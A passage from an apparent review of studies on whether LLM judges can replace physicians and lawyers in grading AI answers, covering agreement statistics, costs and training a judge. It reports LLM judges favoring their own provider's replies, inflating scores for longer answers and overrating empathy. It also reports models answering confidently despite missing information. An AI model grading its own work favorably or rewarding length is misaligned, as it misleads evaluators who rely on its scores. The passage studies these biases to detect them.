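- whether reasoning mode was on, if the model has one

These details would take about 500 characters. The checklist's separate specification instead treats the version and test date as the essential items, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two rules. For consumer chatbots, the date should be essential. Reporting these details lets readers judge whether a result applies to the model they use.

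Gringras and Salahshoor also suggest that research funders pay for access to the strongest models. They have not estimated how much this would narrow the gap. This funding would probably help most with large automated tests, where model fees make up more of the budget than in expert-rated studies.

A new model's release does not make findings about older models false. If therapists found in 2024 that a chatbot missed signs of suicidal intent, that finding still holds for the version they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that they measured how far tested models were from the best available one, not whether any paper's findings were correct. Gabashvili notes that a successor may do no better on the same task, and warns against valuing recency so highly that researchers stop repeating studies or deliberately testing older models.

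## How closely LLM judges match experts

On some medical and legal tasks, LLM judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. On others they do much worse, and a judge's results on one task don't predict its results on the next. A team therefore needs experts to rate some answers before it can trust a judge to rate the rest.

### How teams build and check a judge

Most judges are general-purpose models with a detailed prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, of which 132 shaped the judge through its prompt. Only 18 combined several judgments, and 10 trained the judge further on examples.

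Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, built an LLM judge for AI summaries of patient records. Doctors use these summaries to catch up on a patient's earlier visits. Like the human raters, the judge receives the patient's notes, the summary, the specialty of the doctor who will read it, and a rubric covering nine qualities, such as accuracy and organization. It returns one score per quality in a machine-readable format.

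Croxford and colleagues warn that a vague rubric misleads an LLM judge as much as a person. Scores are hard to interpret if, for example, a quality is called "implausible" but a 5 means highly plausible. The harm scale in Jafari and colleagues' study of psychiatrists had a similar problem.

To check a judge, the team runs it on answers that experts have already rated, excluding any answers used to write the prompt or train the judge. The result means little until the team knows how well the experts agree with one another, because no judge can match two physicians who often score the same answer differently.

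*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar et al., 2026) describes two medical benchmarks on which LLM judges agreed with clinicians only modestly, but about as closely as clinicians agreed with one another. On HealthBench, the balanced F1 was 0.57 to 0.71 between models and physicians, and 0.57 to 0.73 among physicians. On MedHELM, a panel of LLM judges had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.47 with clinicians, who reached 0.43 among themselves.

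A judge can also agree with experts on a high percentage of items even if its scores contain no information about quality. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the median expert rating for fluency was 5 out of 5 for 86 percent of 1,600 summaries. A program that gave every summary a 5 would agree with the experts 86 percent of the time, but its kappa would be zero. Gemma 3 matched the experts on only 13 percent of summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25 percent. Yet both models' unrounded scores tended to be higher where the experts' were higher, so they contained some information about quality.

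### Ten minutes or 22 seconds

Physicians in Croxford and colleagues' study needed about ten minutes to rate a summary. The best LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. At the $72 an hour that Hisada and colleagues paid, ten minutes of a physician's time would cost $12.

On 40 summaries set aside for testing, the median score from seven runs of the judge had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.818 with the median score from seven physicians. Seven consecutive runs would cost about 35 cents and take two and a half minutes.

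The ICC is also a generous measure, because the version the team used describes the reliability of the two medians averaged together and ignores any constant difference between them. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.69 for a single median, close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.677 that the paper also reports. That is still good agreement for a task that requires reading notes from several visits.

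When the LLM judge replaced one of the seven physicians, the panel's reliability hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one member in seven has little influence on the result.

Croxford and colleagues also had several copies of o3-mini discuss the scores, which lowered the ICC to 0.768. In one case, a single copy working alone gave a summary 3 for organization, the same as the physicians' median, because the summary placed an event at the wrong time. In the discussion, both copies gave it a 5 for being chronological, and the copy in charge accepted that score.

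On a different summarization task that used records from another hospital system, o3-mini's ICC was 0.710. The team tested the judge only on summaries.

### Results from many studies

Li, Li and colleagues collected the agreement between judges and experts wherever studies reported it in comparable form.

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
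| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

LLM judges mostly matched experts best on narrow tasks with clear criteria. Raw agreement was 0.96 for multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines and 0.89 for checking 13,290 statements in hospital summaries against patients' records, compared with 0.73 for the counseling answers in *CounselBench*.

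Li, Akhtar and colleagues found the same pattern in their 49 studies. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning.

These ranges probably make LLM judges look better than they are, since a team whose judge did badly has less reason to publish the result. Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three experts each.

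High agreement can also fall sharply when the material changes. In one study that Li, Li and colleagues reviewed, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers altered the medical concepts it was checking.

### Why one judge scored both 0.83 and 0.51

An LLM judge's apparent quality can depend more on how agreement with experts is defined than on which model is used. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), GPT-4 and four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries, choosing the better one or calling a tie. GPT-4 agreed with at least one expert on 83 percent of pairs, but with the majority of experts on only 51 percent.

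The experts disagreed so often that matching one of them was easy. All four made the same choice on 19 percent of pairs, and exactly three did on another 35 percent. A program that picked one of the three options at random would match at least one expert a third of the time when all four agreed, two-thirds of the time when they had picked two different options, and every time when they had picked all three. Its overall rate would therefore be:

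0.19 × 1/3 + 0.35 × 2/3 + 0.46 × (between 2/3 and 1) = 0.60 to 0.76

The range is there because the paper doesn't report how many options the experts picked for the remaining 46 percent of pairs. GPT-4's 83 percent is only moderately better than random choice. Its 51 percent agreement with the majority is lower but easier to interpret, since random choice would score about 33 percent.

When a benchmark treats the expert panel's consensus as the standard, the majority vote is the better reference for an LLM judge. Agreement with at least one expert can show that the judge's choices are defensible, provided the team also reports how often that agreement would occur by chance.

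Neither reference is reliable in this study, though. Kappa between pairs of experts averaged 0.04 to 0.24, depending on the dataset. When the experts split two against two, the majority rule recorded a tie, even if none of them thought the summaries were equally good.

GPT-4 matched the experts better when comparing the two models that wrote the summaries. Leaving out ties, the experts preferred Llama 2 to GPT-3.5 in 68 percent of pairs, and GPT-4 did in 66 percent. But the experts and GPT-4 were much further apart on some datasets. On one, the experts preferred Llama 2 in 89 percent of pairs, while GPT-4 did in 62 percent. On another, the experts favored GPT-3.5 while GPT-4 favored Llama 2, although the experts picked a winner in only about 20 of those pairs.

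### Training a judge on a few cases

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small amount of training could bring an LLM judge's scores closer to those of a particular panel of physicians. They collected 9,217 scores from seven published studies, in which eleven physicians had graded answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models.

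The team trained the open model Qwen3-32B on part of this collection to make PrecepTron. The table shows how often each judge's score was close to the physicians' score, meaning within one point on the five-point scale used for the published and emergency cases, or differing by no more than 10 percent of the maximum score on the other tasks.

| Task | Physicians with one another | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen before training | PrecepTron |
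|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 82% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning (19-point rubric) | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 46% | 61% |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 76% | 81% |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 91% |

None of the three commercial models matched the physicians on every task. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini scored answers as well as a physician did, while Claude and GPT-5 misscored about 70 percent of answers despite using the same rubric. A team could not have corrected for a model's general strictness, because strictness could change with the type of case. Claude was the harshest of the three on the published cases, giving an average score of 71 percent against the physicians' 88, but it was more generous than the physicians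 on the emergency cases.

PrecepTron was trained with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of adjustable weights. Each version was trained on only 2 to 46 cases, though a case could have many answers. The version for diagnostic reasoning, for example, was trained on 93 answers to two cases.

Most of the answers had high scores, so the team repeated the lower-scoring ones during training. Without this, the judge for consultation notes drifted towards the most common scores, and its kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 while its percentage agreement stayed about the same. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was no substitute for training. On consultation notes, it reduced Qwen's agreement from 76 to 67 percent.

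PrecepTron equalled or beat the physicians on three of the five tasks by percentage agreement, but on only one by kappa (the published cases, 0.71 against 0.68). On management decisions, its kappa was 0.78, lower than the physicians' 0.90 and the kappas of all three commercial models. The comparison also favors the LLM judges, for the same reason as in Hisada and colleagues' study. "Physician-level" is therefore a fair description for some of these tasks but not all five.

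PrecepTron was accurate enough to reproduce the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. One study found that GPT-4 did at least as well as physicians at diagnostic reasoning, and another found that OpenAI's o1 matched internists at each stage of an emergency visit. Buckley and colleagues left out the cases they had used for training.

PrecepTron learned its standard from the same physicians and would repeat their mistakes, so this isn't independent confirmation. A team could still use it to test a new model against an old study's standard without finding the original panel, provided it is also accurate on answers from models that didn't exist when it was trained.

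Retraining a diagnostic reasoning judge on human-written answers alone revealed no sign that the standard version had learned to reward an AI writing style. But the AI answers in that test came from older models, GPT-4 and o1.

### High scores from the first 40 words

Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the beginning of each case, added a little more text at a time, and had PrecepTron grade every answer. This experiment would have been impractical with physicians as graders, but PrecepTron's grading was cheap.

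GPT-5 tried to diagnose 50 published cases from roughly the first 40 words of each text, which was typically about 1,080 words long. Its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 42 percent of cases. When it could give only one diagnosis, it was right in 12 percent. The cases were too recent for GPT-5 to have seen them in training.

One case began "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this", and GPT-5's first suggestion, a rare autoimmune brain inflammation, was correct. The model had no symptoms to use, so it guessed from the patient's age and sex and perhaps the style of the text. The journal publishes unusual cases, so a rare disease is a better guess there than in a clinic.

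On the other two tasks, GPT-5 could score well without the right answer. It reached 80 percent of the points on all four diagnostic reasoning cases within 50 tokens (about 40 words). In one case, a 63-year-old woman with worsening fatigue had pernicious anemia. GPT-5 suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression instead, but still scored above 80 percent because the rubric gives points for the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

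Four of the five management questions also reached 80 percent that early. Some of them revealed key details. One asked whether to drain fluid from the abdomen and chest of a patient with cirrhosis, and the standard advice hardly depends on the rest of the case.

These rubrics therefore reward a plausible first impression and may not measure whether a model uses later information or revises its answer. Agreement with physicians shows only that an LLM judge applies the rubric as they do. Closer agreement wouldn't fix the problem, because physicians using the same rubric would give the same points.

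PrecepTron also made some errors of its own. In one case, the patient had a hole between the esophagus and the sac around the heart after treatment for an irregular heartbeat. None of GPT-5's three suggestions mentioned the hole, but PrecepTron gave the list full marks. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment that may reflect lenient grading by physicians in the training data.

### A panel of judges at a Johannesburg hospital

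*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with a second human panel. The study tested ten models on real cases from a large public hospital in South Africa. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases in full, agreed on a diagnosis, and scored one model's answer per case. Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 then separately scored all the models' answers, and the researchers averaged their scores.

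A second panel of human specialists rescored 30 of the answers. The table shows how well they and the three judges matched the first panels.

| Quality scored | Correlation, LLM judges | Correlation, second panel | Kappa, LLM judges | Kappa, second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| List of alternatives | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
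| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The judges scored higher on every measure, but their lead in kappa is small, only 0.01 for patient safety. The sample is also small. A correlation of 0.40 from 30 answers has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.66.

The second panel saw only the first panel's conclusions and the model's answer, not the patients' records. The comparison was fair because the LLM judges didn't see the records either, but specialists with the full records might have matched the first panel better. The result supports using LLM judges to compare an answer with a diagnosis that experts have already settled, but it doesn't show that the judges could settle the diagnosis themselves.

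The three LLM judges were about one point stricter than the expert panels on a five-point scale, and the team used the panels' scores to correct for this. All three judges ranked GPT-5.1 first and the hospital's own ward diagnoses last. The panels cost about $40 per case, or $12,000 for the 300 cases.

Pooling several judges can raise or lower agreement with experts. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, cites an experiment in which pooling three judges raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 on a weighted kappa over the best single judge. But when Buckley and colleagues averaged Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 on diagnostic reasoning, agreement was 44 percent, compared with 68 percent for Gemini alone. Averaging reduces random errors, but when two judges err in the same direction, the average is less accurate than a good third judge alone.

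### LLM judges and lawyers

*BenGER* (2026) tests whether an LLM judge can replace a lawyer in grading solutions to German legal cases. Several reviewers graded the solutions independently, and their highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average. The LLM judge's average mark was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average.

A judge can get that near-perfect average and still misgrade individual solutions, because marks that are too high and too low cancel out. The benchmark therefore also uses a replacement test, which leaves out each reviewer in turn and checks whether the judge represents the remaining reviewers at least as well as the missing one did. A judge passes if it succeeds for at least half of the reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded for 40 percent and narrowly failed.

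The most worrying result came from a separate comparison with the expert who had created the cases. GPT-5.4 mini passed with 60 percent on solutions written by people but scored zero on those written by LLMs. Evaluations of AI models consist entirely of AI answers, so a judge could pass a check on human exam scripts and still fail on the answers it would be used to grade.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, 2026), three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. All 29 gave similar marks on ten of the answers. The other five answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive statute, a case the official marking rules don't cover. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

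Of the 26 judges, 22 graded like the two generous examiners or close to them, and none consistently graded like the strict one. The test covered only 15 answers, but the problem is probably common. A team that picks the judge that agrees most with the examiners will tend to pick one that follows the majority, and adding more judges won't restore the minority's view. If the strict examiner is right about what a client needs, every score will be too high.

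LLM judges do better at ranking models than at marking single answers. In *LexRubric* (2026), an LLM judge and three legal experts agreed on 79 percent of rubric items, with a kappa of only 0.59. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, reports that the judge's ranking of the models correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.80. It also reports that on Greek bar exam answers, an LLM judge compared systems about as accurately as one human annotator did.

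Human raters may not need to be lawyers if they have an official answer to compare against. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of its authors rated answers using the official answer and the relevant statutes, and agreed with a kappa of 0.88. The LLM judge agreed with the human raters on 88 percent of GPT-4o's answers, but it gave the model a score of 62 percent, compared with 72 percent from the raters. The judge's score was lower because nearly all of its errors were correct answers that it marked wrong, often because they weren't specific enough.

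### Which tasks support substitution

An LLM judge can reasonably replace experts for checking statements against a patient's record, an official answer or a diagnosis experts have agreed on. It can often rank models by average score if the gaps between those scores are larger than the judge's likely errors. Replacing experts is hard to justify when they disagree about the standard itself, or when the verdict on a single answer matters, such as when a reply could endanger someone.

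A team can choose between experts and LLM judges separately for each criterion in an evaluation. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested LLM judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. The kappa between a panel of three judges and the human consensus was 0.74 overall, 0.97 for the criterion "No Referral" and 0.34 for "Embellishes". Clinicians could keep rating "Embellishes" and leave "No Referral" to the LLM judges.

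*DistressBench* (2026) also got good results on crisis support by asking yes-or-no questions. Its three LLM judges had an average kappa of 0.73 with individual clinicians, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. The 0.73 is probably somewhat high, because the team used the same clinicians' labels to choose the best of 455 possible panels of judges. *DistressBench* presents the result as a diagnostic, not as proof that the judges are more expert than clinicians.

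### How many expert ratings the check needs

Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 answers, each rated by at least two physicians. The answers should include weak ones, since a set of mostly good answers is a poor test of whether the judge can recognize a bad one.

At 15 minutes per rating, two physicians would need 50 hours in total to rate 100 answers, which would cost $3,600 at the Japanese rate. The check would take about two-thirds of the 73 hours estimated earlier for re-rating one new model by hand, so it is cheaper than a single re-rating. Most of the saving comes from later models.

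One hundred expert-graded answers are enough to identify a poor judge, as Claude was on the 19-point rubric, but not to show that a judge is as good as a physician. If a judge agrees with the experts on 80 of the 100, its true agreement rate could be from about 72 to 88 percent. Narrowing that range to 76 to 84 percent takes 400 answers, which require 200 hours and $14,400 to grade. A team that also trains its judge needs additional graded answers, because it can't test the judge on the answers used for training.

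Measuring how often an LLM judge misses rare, dangerous replies requires a targeted sample. If one reply in 20 is dangerous, 100 random replies will contain about five, too few to estimate the miss rate. Even if the team collects 30 dangerous replies and the judge catches all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about one in ten.

A check against experts applies to one judge on one kind of task, and the judge's developer can retire it. GPT-4o was the most common judge in the studies that Li, Li and colleagues reviewed, appearing in 34 of the 134. Teams that relied on it will have to validate a replacement when OpenAI shuts it down. A hospital can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers. One such model, PrecepTron, needs a single 80-gigabyte graphics card.

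## What is lost when an LLM judge replaces experts

An LLM judge can agree with experts on almost every answer and still miss one kind of failure completely. For *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three LLM judges labeled 95 simulated emergency-care conversations by how the AI model responded to the patient. On the main question, whether the model gave in, the panel's kappa was 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other, and the physicians' kappa with each other was also 0.936.

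The two physicians labeled 5 and 10 conversations as avoidance, while the panel of LLM judges never used that label. The panel counted 53 appropriate refusals, compared with the physicians' 47 and 42, so it probably gave some models credit for refusing when they had only dodged the request. A team could rely on these judges to measure how often models give in, but the judges would overstate how often models refuse properly.

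### Four models answer half a message

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether models notice that they lack the facts to answer safely. The experiment used 50 HealthBench conversations with the second half of the user's last message deleted. A good reply would point out the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question, rather than answer confidently as if nothing were missing. When one message broke off in the middle of a question about cocaine, Gemini 3.5 Flash remarked that the question seemed incomplete, but guessed the rest and gave a firm answer.

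GPT-5.5 first judged all 200 replies alone, including its own. Afrasyab then had the other three models under test judge the same replies. The table shows how many replies each judge approved.

| Model that wrote the replies | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
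| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 56% | 72% |
| All models | 84% | 81% | 72% | 76% |

Any two judges agreed on 88 percent of replies on average, but the choice of judge still changed the result. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it came second, with 14 percent of its own replies rated overconfident. The other three judges put the figure at 30 percent, which placed it behind Grok. A hospital choosing between those two models would have picked a different one depending on the judges. Claude Opus did best and Gemini worst either way, although the paper's abstract suggests that first place changed too.

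### Separating favoritism from leniency

GPT-5.5 may have scored itself highly because it favors its own replies or because it is lenient with everyone. Afrasyab separated the two by comparing how much more generous GPT-5.5 was than the other judges, first on its own replies and then on everyone else's:

GPT-5.5's replies: 86 percent approved by GPT-5.5 − 70 percent by the other judges = 16 points

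Other models' replies: 83 percent approved by GPT-5.5 − 78 percent by the other judges = 5 points

Same-provider effect: 16 − 5 = 11 points

The adjustment matters for strict judges as well. Grok approved its own replies 5 points less often than the other judges did, but it approved other models' replies about 9 points less often, so relative to its usual strictness it favored its own by 4 points. This self-preference was 11 points for Gemini and −2 for Claude Opus.

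A regression on all the judgments, controlling for each model's quality and each judge's leniency, also showed a same-provider effect, with the odds of approval about 42 percent higher when the judge and the writer came from the same company (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 75 percent). Afrasyab also tried all 24 ways of assigning each judge a different model as its "own". The true assignment gave the strongest effect, which would happen by chance one time in 24 (p = 0.04), the lowest p-value this test can produce with four judges. For GPT-5.5 alone, the data are compatible with no effect.

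Each company had only one model in the study, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 favors OpenAI's models or any text that resembles its own. If it favors text like its own, judges from other companies might also favor models that write like them. Afrasyab also cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted with objective rubrics and could shift HealthBench-style scores by several points.

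In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B grade medical second opinions from eight models, including itself. It gave full marks for management to all of its own free-form reports that it scored on that criterion. The average across all eight models was 2.44 out of 3, and even GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, averaged 2.77. No physician scored those reports, so it is unclear whether GPT-OSS-120B's plans deserved full marks. Bokov and colleagues list the self-grading as a limitation.

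The easiest precaution is never to use a model as the only judge of its own answers. In Afrasyab's data, the panel of four judges ranked the models in the same order no matter which judge was left out.

### How the clinicians scored the same replies

Two independent clinicians, identified only as O and G, rated 50 of the 200 replies without knowing which model had written them or how the judges had scored them. Afrasyab, also a physician, was the third rater.

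| Rater | Replies approved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Clinician G | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |
| Clinician O | 52% |

Clinician O rated 48 percent of the replies overconfident, while GPT-5.5 rated 16 percent overconfident. All four LLM judges were significantly more lenient than O, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than Clinician G, and Grok was slightly stricter than G. The study therefore shows that LLM judges can be much more lenient than a careful clinician, but not that they are more lenient than clinicians in general.

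O and G agreed on 37 of the 50 replies, a kappa of 0.47. Where they disagreed, both may have had good reasons, as with the psychiatrists who scored boundaries differently. One clinician might want a model to ask for the missing facts before it gives any advice, while another might accept cautious advice that says how it would change with those facts. The rubric allowed only a yes or no, so a reply with sensible interim advice could fail.

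Afrasyab also used the first 50 conversations in the set instead of a random selection, and the deletions were crude. Of the 33 different messages behind the clinicians' sample, 14 could still be answered and 7 were writing or administrative tasks. Excluding these messages made the judges look worse. On the 28 replies to clinical questions that had lost important information, the judges' approval rate was 29 points above the human majority's, compared with 21 points for the full sample.

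Afrasyab decided which messages belonged in that smaller group, and also founded the company that paid for the study. The human majority mostly reflects the ratings of Afrasyab and O, who agreed on 47 of the 50 replies. The separate comparisons with O and G are better evidence because they don't depend on Afrasyab's ratings.

### Why adding judges doesn't remove a shared error

A vote among several judges corrects a mistake only if most of them avoid it. Suppose 100 replies are dangerous and each of three judges misses 20 of them. If the judges err independently, the chance that at least two miss a given reply is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, so a majority vote misses about 10 replies.

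Now suppose 15 of the replies are dangerous for a reason no judge recognizes, such as a drug interaction missing from their training data. Each judge still misses 20, those 15 plus 5 others at random.

| Number of judges | Dangerous replies missed if errors are independent | Dangerous replies missed if 15 errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 15 |

However many judges the team adds, the vote will still miss those 15.

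The judges in Afrasyab's experiment seem to have shared many errors. Clinician O rejected 24 of the 50 replies. Of those 24, GPT-5.5 approved 17, Claude Opus 16, Gemini 12 and Grok 9. If they had erred independently, all four would have approved about two of the rejected replies:

24 × 17/24 × 16/24 × 12/24 × 9/24 = 2.1

All four approved eight. O may have been too strict about some of these, but even Clinician G rejected 5 of the 31 replies that all the judges approved.

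Requiring all four judges to approve a reply, instead of relying on GPT-5.5 alone, cuts the number of wrongly approved replies from 17 to 8 by O's standard. However, it also raises the number of good replies rejected from 2 to 9 by G's standard. A team has to decide which mistake is worse before it chooses a voting rule.

LLM judges from different companies can share a bias. Bassett and colleagues chose three judges for diversity, but their scores agreed so closely that the median offered no clear advantage over the mean. They were also stricter than the specialists. The team could correct for this general strictness, but that correction wouldn't help with particular dangers that all three judges overlooked.

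In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges repeated a head-to-head comparison that specialists had already made, using the same questions and answers. They generally agreed with the specialists on the best model but ranked the others differently and exaggerated the winning margins. Pooling the judges didn't help, and their average correlation with the specialists was −0.067, or practically none.

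### Judges that match doctors on some criteria only

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with six general practitioners from a Rwandan district hospital. The study used 524 questions of the kind community health workers ask, with answers from AI models and Rwandan clinicians. The doctors and the LLM judges scored each answer on 11 criteria, and the doctors discussed any difference of more than one point.

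A judge matched the doctors on a criterion if its average score was at least 95 percent likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 matched them on four criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Some of the other results were inconclusive, so failing this test doesn't always mean a large error. Averaged over all the criteria, Claude was only slightly stricter than the doctors, so a team that looked only at that average would have missed its errors on individual criteria.

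All five LLM judges failed to assess demographic bias correctly. Nearly all of them gave perfect scores to all of the roughly 3,000 answers, while the doctors found bias in some. Four of the five also scored irrelevant content too leniently, although they were better at detecting important omissions.

Longer answers got higher scores, even though the judges were prompted to ignore length. Each additional standard deviation of length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 3.4 with Gemini and 2.6 with Claude, but only 1.2 with GPT-5 or the doctors. A company could therefore raise its model's score from some judges by making its answers longer.

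Williams and colleagues also combined the judges into a panel. The panel matched the doctors on one criterion when the judges had equal weights, and on five with the best weights. The team chose those weights by fitting them to the same doctors' scores it used for the comparison, so the panel would probably do somewhat worse on new answers.

LLM judges can be too harsh as well as too lenient. In the Rwanda study, Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. GPT-5.5, however, was the most lenient judge in Afrasyab's experiment.

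Bokov and colleagues report that a larger study, by Shi and colleagues (2026), also found that physicians' ratings differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. The study collected ratings from more than 400 physicians on real cases from several centers. Bokov and colleagues conclude that a team should check its LLM judge separately on each criterion, since a judge that recognizes a factually complete answer may still be poor at assessing treatment or safety.

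Better rubrics can prevent some of these failures. HealthBench's developers reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria they examined. HealthBench's rubrics are used to check whether an answer meets a specific requirement, such as giving the right dose, while Williams and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 5 on broad qualities. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* suggests that a ten-point scale and overly broad criteria may explain why an earlier mental health study found very little agreement.

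*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that an LLM judge given a clearly structured task closely reproduced physicians' verdicts on answers to patients' questions about medical procedures. The paper still recommends using the judge for screening and having people review uncertain or safety-sensitive cases.

### Empathy and safety in therapy replies

In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLM judges can score therapy dialogue. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges scored replies to 1,000 counseling messages on a five-point scale. Each message had ten replies, nine from AI models and one from a person. The researchers excluded any scores an LLM judge gave to its own replies.

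The table shows how far the judges' average score was above the experts', and the intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently each judge ranked the models as the experts did.

| Quality | Average inflation | Consistency, worst to best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +0.69 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Helpfulness | +0.58 | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Guidance | +0.49 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Relevance | +0.32 | 0.31 to 0.73 |
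| Understanding | +0.27 | 0.36 to 0.87 |
| Safety | +0.20 | 0.26 to 0.69 |
| Informativeness | +0.08 | 0.86 to 0.92 |

The LLM judges inflated empathy scores most. The experts gave an average of about 4.0, while the judges' averages ranged from 4.6 to 4.8. If a clinic required a score of 4.5 for empathy, a typical model would pass with any of the four judges and fail with the experts.

Although their average empathy scores differed from the experts', the LLM judges ranked models by empathy in much the same order. Wide confidence intervals make this less certain than it was for guidance or informativeness. The judges' rankings were least reliable for safety and relevance, neither of which is an emotional quality. Subtracting a fixed amount from each judge's scores might correct the empathy average, but it wouldn't fix a wrong ranking.

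The poor result for safety may partly reflect how little the experts' average safety scores varied between AI models, from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. The consistency figures compare averages over as many as 1,000 replies per model, so they don't show whether an LLM judge would catch a single dangerous reply.

The experts' scores are a rough standard. The experts spent five to ten minutes on each message and its ten replies and entered 70 scores in that time, or one every four to nine seconds. Slower raters might have had higher or lower agreement with the LLM judges.

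### Harms the rubric leaves out

All these figures compare scores on criteria written in advance. An LLM judge that can answer only "met" or "not met" cannot report a danger the rubric doesn't mention. A physician grading the same reply might notice that it recommends a drug the patient is allergic to, and tell the organizers. The reviewers in Japan found dozens of faults in the rubric itself while grading. A team can ask its judge to list any other concerns, but would still need experts to find out what the judge overlooks.

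An LLM judge also sees only the text the team gives it. Williams and colleagues describe a user who mentions losing a job and then asks a chatbot for a list of nearby bridges. If the judge sees only the request, answering it looks harmless. A therapist given only the request might ask for the rest of the conversation before scoring the reply.

Experts can also say that they don't know enough to give a score. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether LLM judges can recognize when to abstain. According to Afrasyab's summary of German research on this problem, LLM judges agreed with physicians about as well as clinicians do, but lacked the clinicians' caution.

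### Local standards and professional responsibility

Local experts have knowledge that a general-purpose LLM judge may not apply. The Rwandan doctors came from a panel that the hospital and the national health agency chose to represent frontline care. Williams and colleagues gave the LLM judges a general rubric without detailed Rwandan guidelines, and think adding those guidelines might have narrowed the gap. The judges did take some account of local conditions, since they handled the criterion on local context better than the one on demographic bias.

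Language also affected how closely the models' scores matched the doctors'. When the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, MedGemma's scores were 0.24 points further from the doctors' and GPT-5's were 0.12 points further, while GPT-OSS's were 0.13 points closer. A team that has checked a judge in English therefore needs to check it again in each other language.

The same problem is likely in law. If the rubric doesn't give a state's own rule, an LLM judge may apply the one most states follow.

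Replacing experts also removes a person who can be held accountable for the verdict. A physician who certifies that a product is safe risks their reputation and perhaps their license. An LLM judge has neither, so responsibility falls on whoever chose it and accepted its scores. This matters most when a hospital uses the verdict to approve a product. Research panels often provide little public accountability anyway, and Clinicians O and G asked not to be named.

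### When the judge itself is replaced

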